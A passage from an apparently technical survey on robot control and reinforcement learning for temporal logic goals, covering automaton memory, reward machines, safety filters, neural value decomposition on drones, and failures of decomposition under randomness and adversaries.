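An automaton state records which part of the task comes next, but not how long the robot has postponed it. If the robot waits at D while the automaton is in the state "wait for $p$", then one step later its position, the automaton state and the value are all unchanged. Running the automaton alongside the robot therefore doesn't prevent postponement. The same problem arises in a finite product MDP, where a robot can wait at a door forever without lowering its value.

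Conversely, a timer alone doesn't show which station is next. The policies of So and colleagues must store that as well. For the two-station formula, this means switching between the policies for $V_P$ and $V_D$, which correspond to the automaton states "wait for $p$" and "wait for $d$".

Their optimal policies cover a large class of formulas. It starts from conditions on the current state, "always $q$", and "always" applied to one or more formulas $q\,\mathsf{U}\,r$. It allows "or", "next", adding a condition on the current state, and $q\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ for any $\varphi$ already in the class. After rewriting, this includes the two-station formula and $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}a \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}b$. So and colleagues name $\mathsf{G}(a \vee \mathsf{F}(b \wedge \mathsf{F}c))$ as a formula that cannot be rewritten to fit, but it is equivalent to

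$$\mathsf{G}(\mathsf{F}b \wedge \mathsf{F}c)\ \vee\ \mathsf{G}a\ \vee\ \mathsf{F}(b \wedge \mathsf{F}c \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{G}a),$$

and each of these parts fits after further rewriting.

The formula $\mathsf{G}(\neg h \vee \mathsf{X}\neg h)$, "never spend two consecutive steps in the hall", is outside the class, because from some point on in a run, formulas in the class can constrain only which labels occur and which recur, not their order. If a deterministic Rabin automaton for an LTL formula runs alongside the system, the formula can be replaced by a condition on the automaton's state, "for at least one pair, $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\neg B \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}G$". This condition does belong to the class, though the automaton can be large.

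Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) combine both kinds of memory in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. Signal temporal logic adds real-time deadlines, as in "be at P within 10 seconds of leaving D". They translate such a formula into an automaton with a clock, and the agent's memory is a list of automaton states with clock values. If the rewards were robustness scores, the agent would instead have to store its recent history, which becomes impractical for long deadlines. In their simulations, rewards from the automaton led to higher satisfaction rates than rewards based on robustness scores.

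### Filters, simulations and drones

So and colleagues also use $Q$ to filter the actions of another policy. The filter allows an action if $Q \ge 0$ and otherwise substitutes the best action. This keeps the formula achievable, but it cannot stop the other policy from postponing the goal forever, just as a shield cannot make the robot leave D. The filter does guarantee success if every "until" in the formula has a deadline.

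In a simulation, two agents on a grid had to fetch their gear, reach a worksite within 60 steps, keep visiting the wood and the saw, and stay exactly two cells apart. One agent followed a policy whose only goals were to get coffee and avoid walls. The pair still completed the task with a filter for the full formula, but blocked each other and got stuck with a filter for safety alone. A small drone with a similar task also succeeded only with the full filter. Both formulas also require recurring visits with no deadline, and the filter's guarantee does not cover those visits.

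To handle larger systems, Sharpless and colleagues train one neural network for all the values in a formula's graph and another for all the policies. They compared this method with four others, including one that runs an automaton alongside the agent. Their method reliably reached up to 128 targets in a fixed order while avoiding buildings. When the targets could be reached in any order, every method got worse as the number of targets grew, but theirs still performed best. It also had the highest success rate on three harder tasks with 18 to 39 dimensions. On real hardware, a drone and a four-legged robot herded three other drones through a narrow gap. Success in the simulations meant satisfying the formula within a finite time, so these results do not prove that the method can make an event recur forever.

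### Chance and opponents

The decomposition assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Sharpless and colleagues note that with random outcomes its equations become inequalities, because averaging does not commute with taking a maximum or minimum. The exact theory therefore doesn't cover the original two-station robot, whose "fast" action has a random outcome. The timer still works with random outcomes if there is a deadline. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) adds the remaining time to the state and makes the target and the forbidden set absorbing. The probability of reaching the target safely by the deadline then equals an ordinary expected sum of rewards.

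An opponent causes a subtler failure. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) gives an example in which a disturbance such as wind moves an object from position 0 at a speed of up to 1 in either direction. The object must pass a checkpoint that is open below position 1.5 between times 1 and 2, and below 2.75 between times 3 and 4. After passing it, the object must not be at or below 1.5 between times 2 and 3. It then only has to last beyond time 4.

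The object always succeeds. If it is below 2.75 at some moment in the second window, that counts as passing the checkpoint. Otherwise the wind has carried it so far that it passed the checkpoint in the first window and stayed above 1.5 afterwards. But the decomposed calculation has to check during the first window whether the rest of the task is guaranteed. At that point the wind could still turn, so there is no guarantee, and the calculation wrongly classifies the task as impossible. A limit-deterministic automaton has the same weakness when an opponent can wait for its guess before acting.

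Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert prove that the decomposition is exact if starting the rest of the task later never makes it easier. This condition holds for reaching several targets by a final time under a fixed constraint, but not for the checkpoint task, where passing the checkpoint late avoids the forbidden zone.
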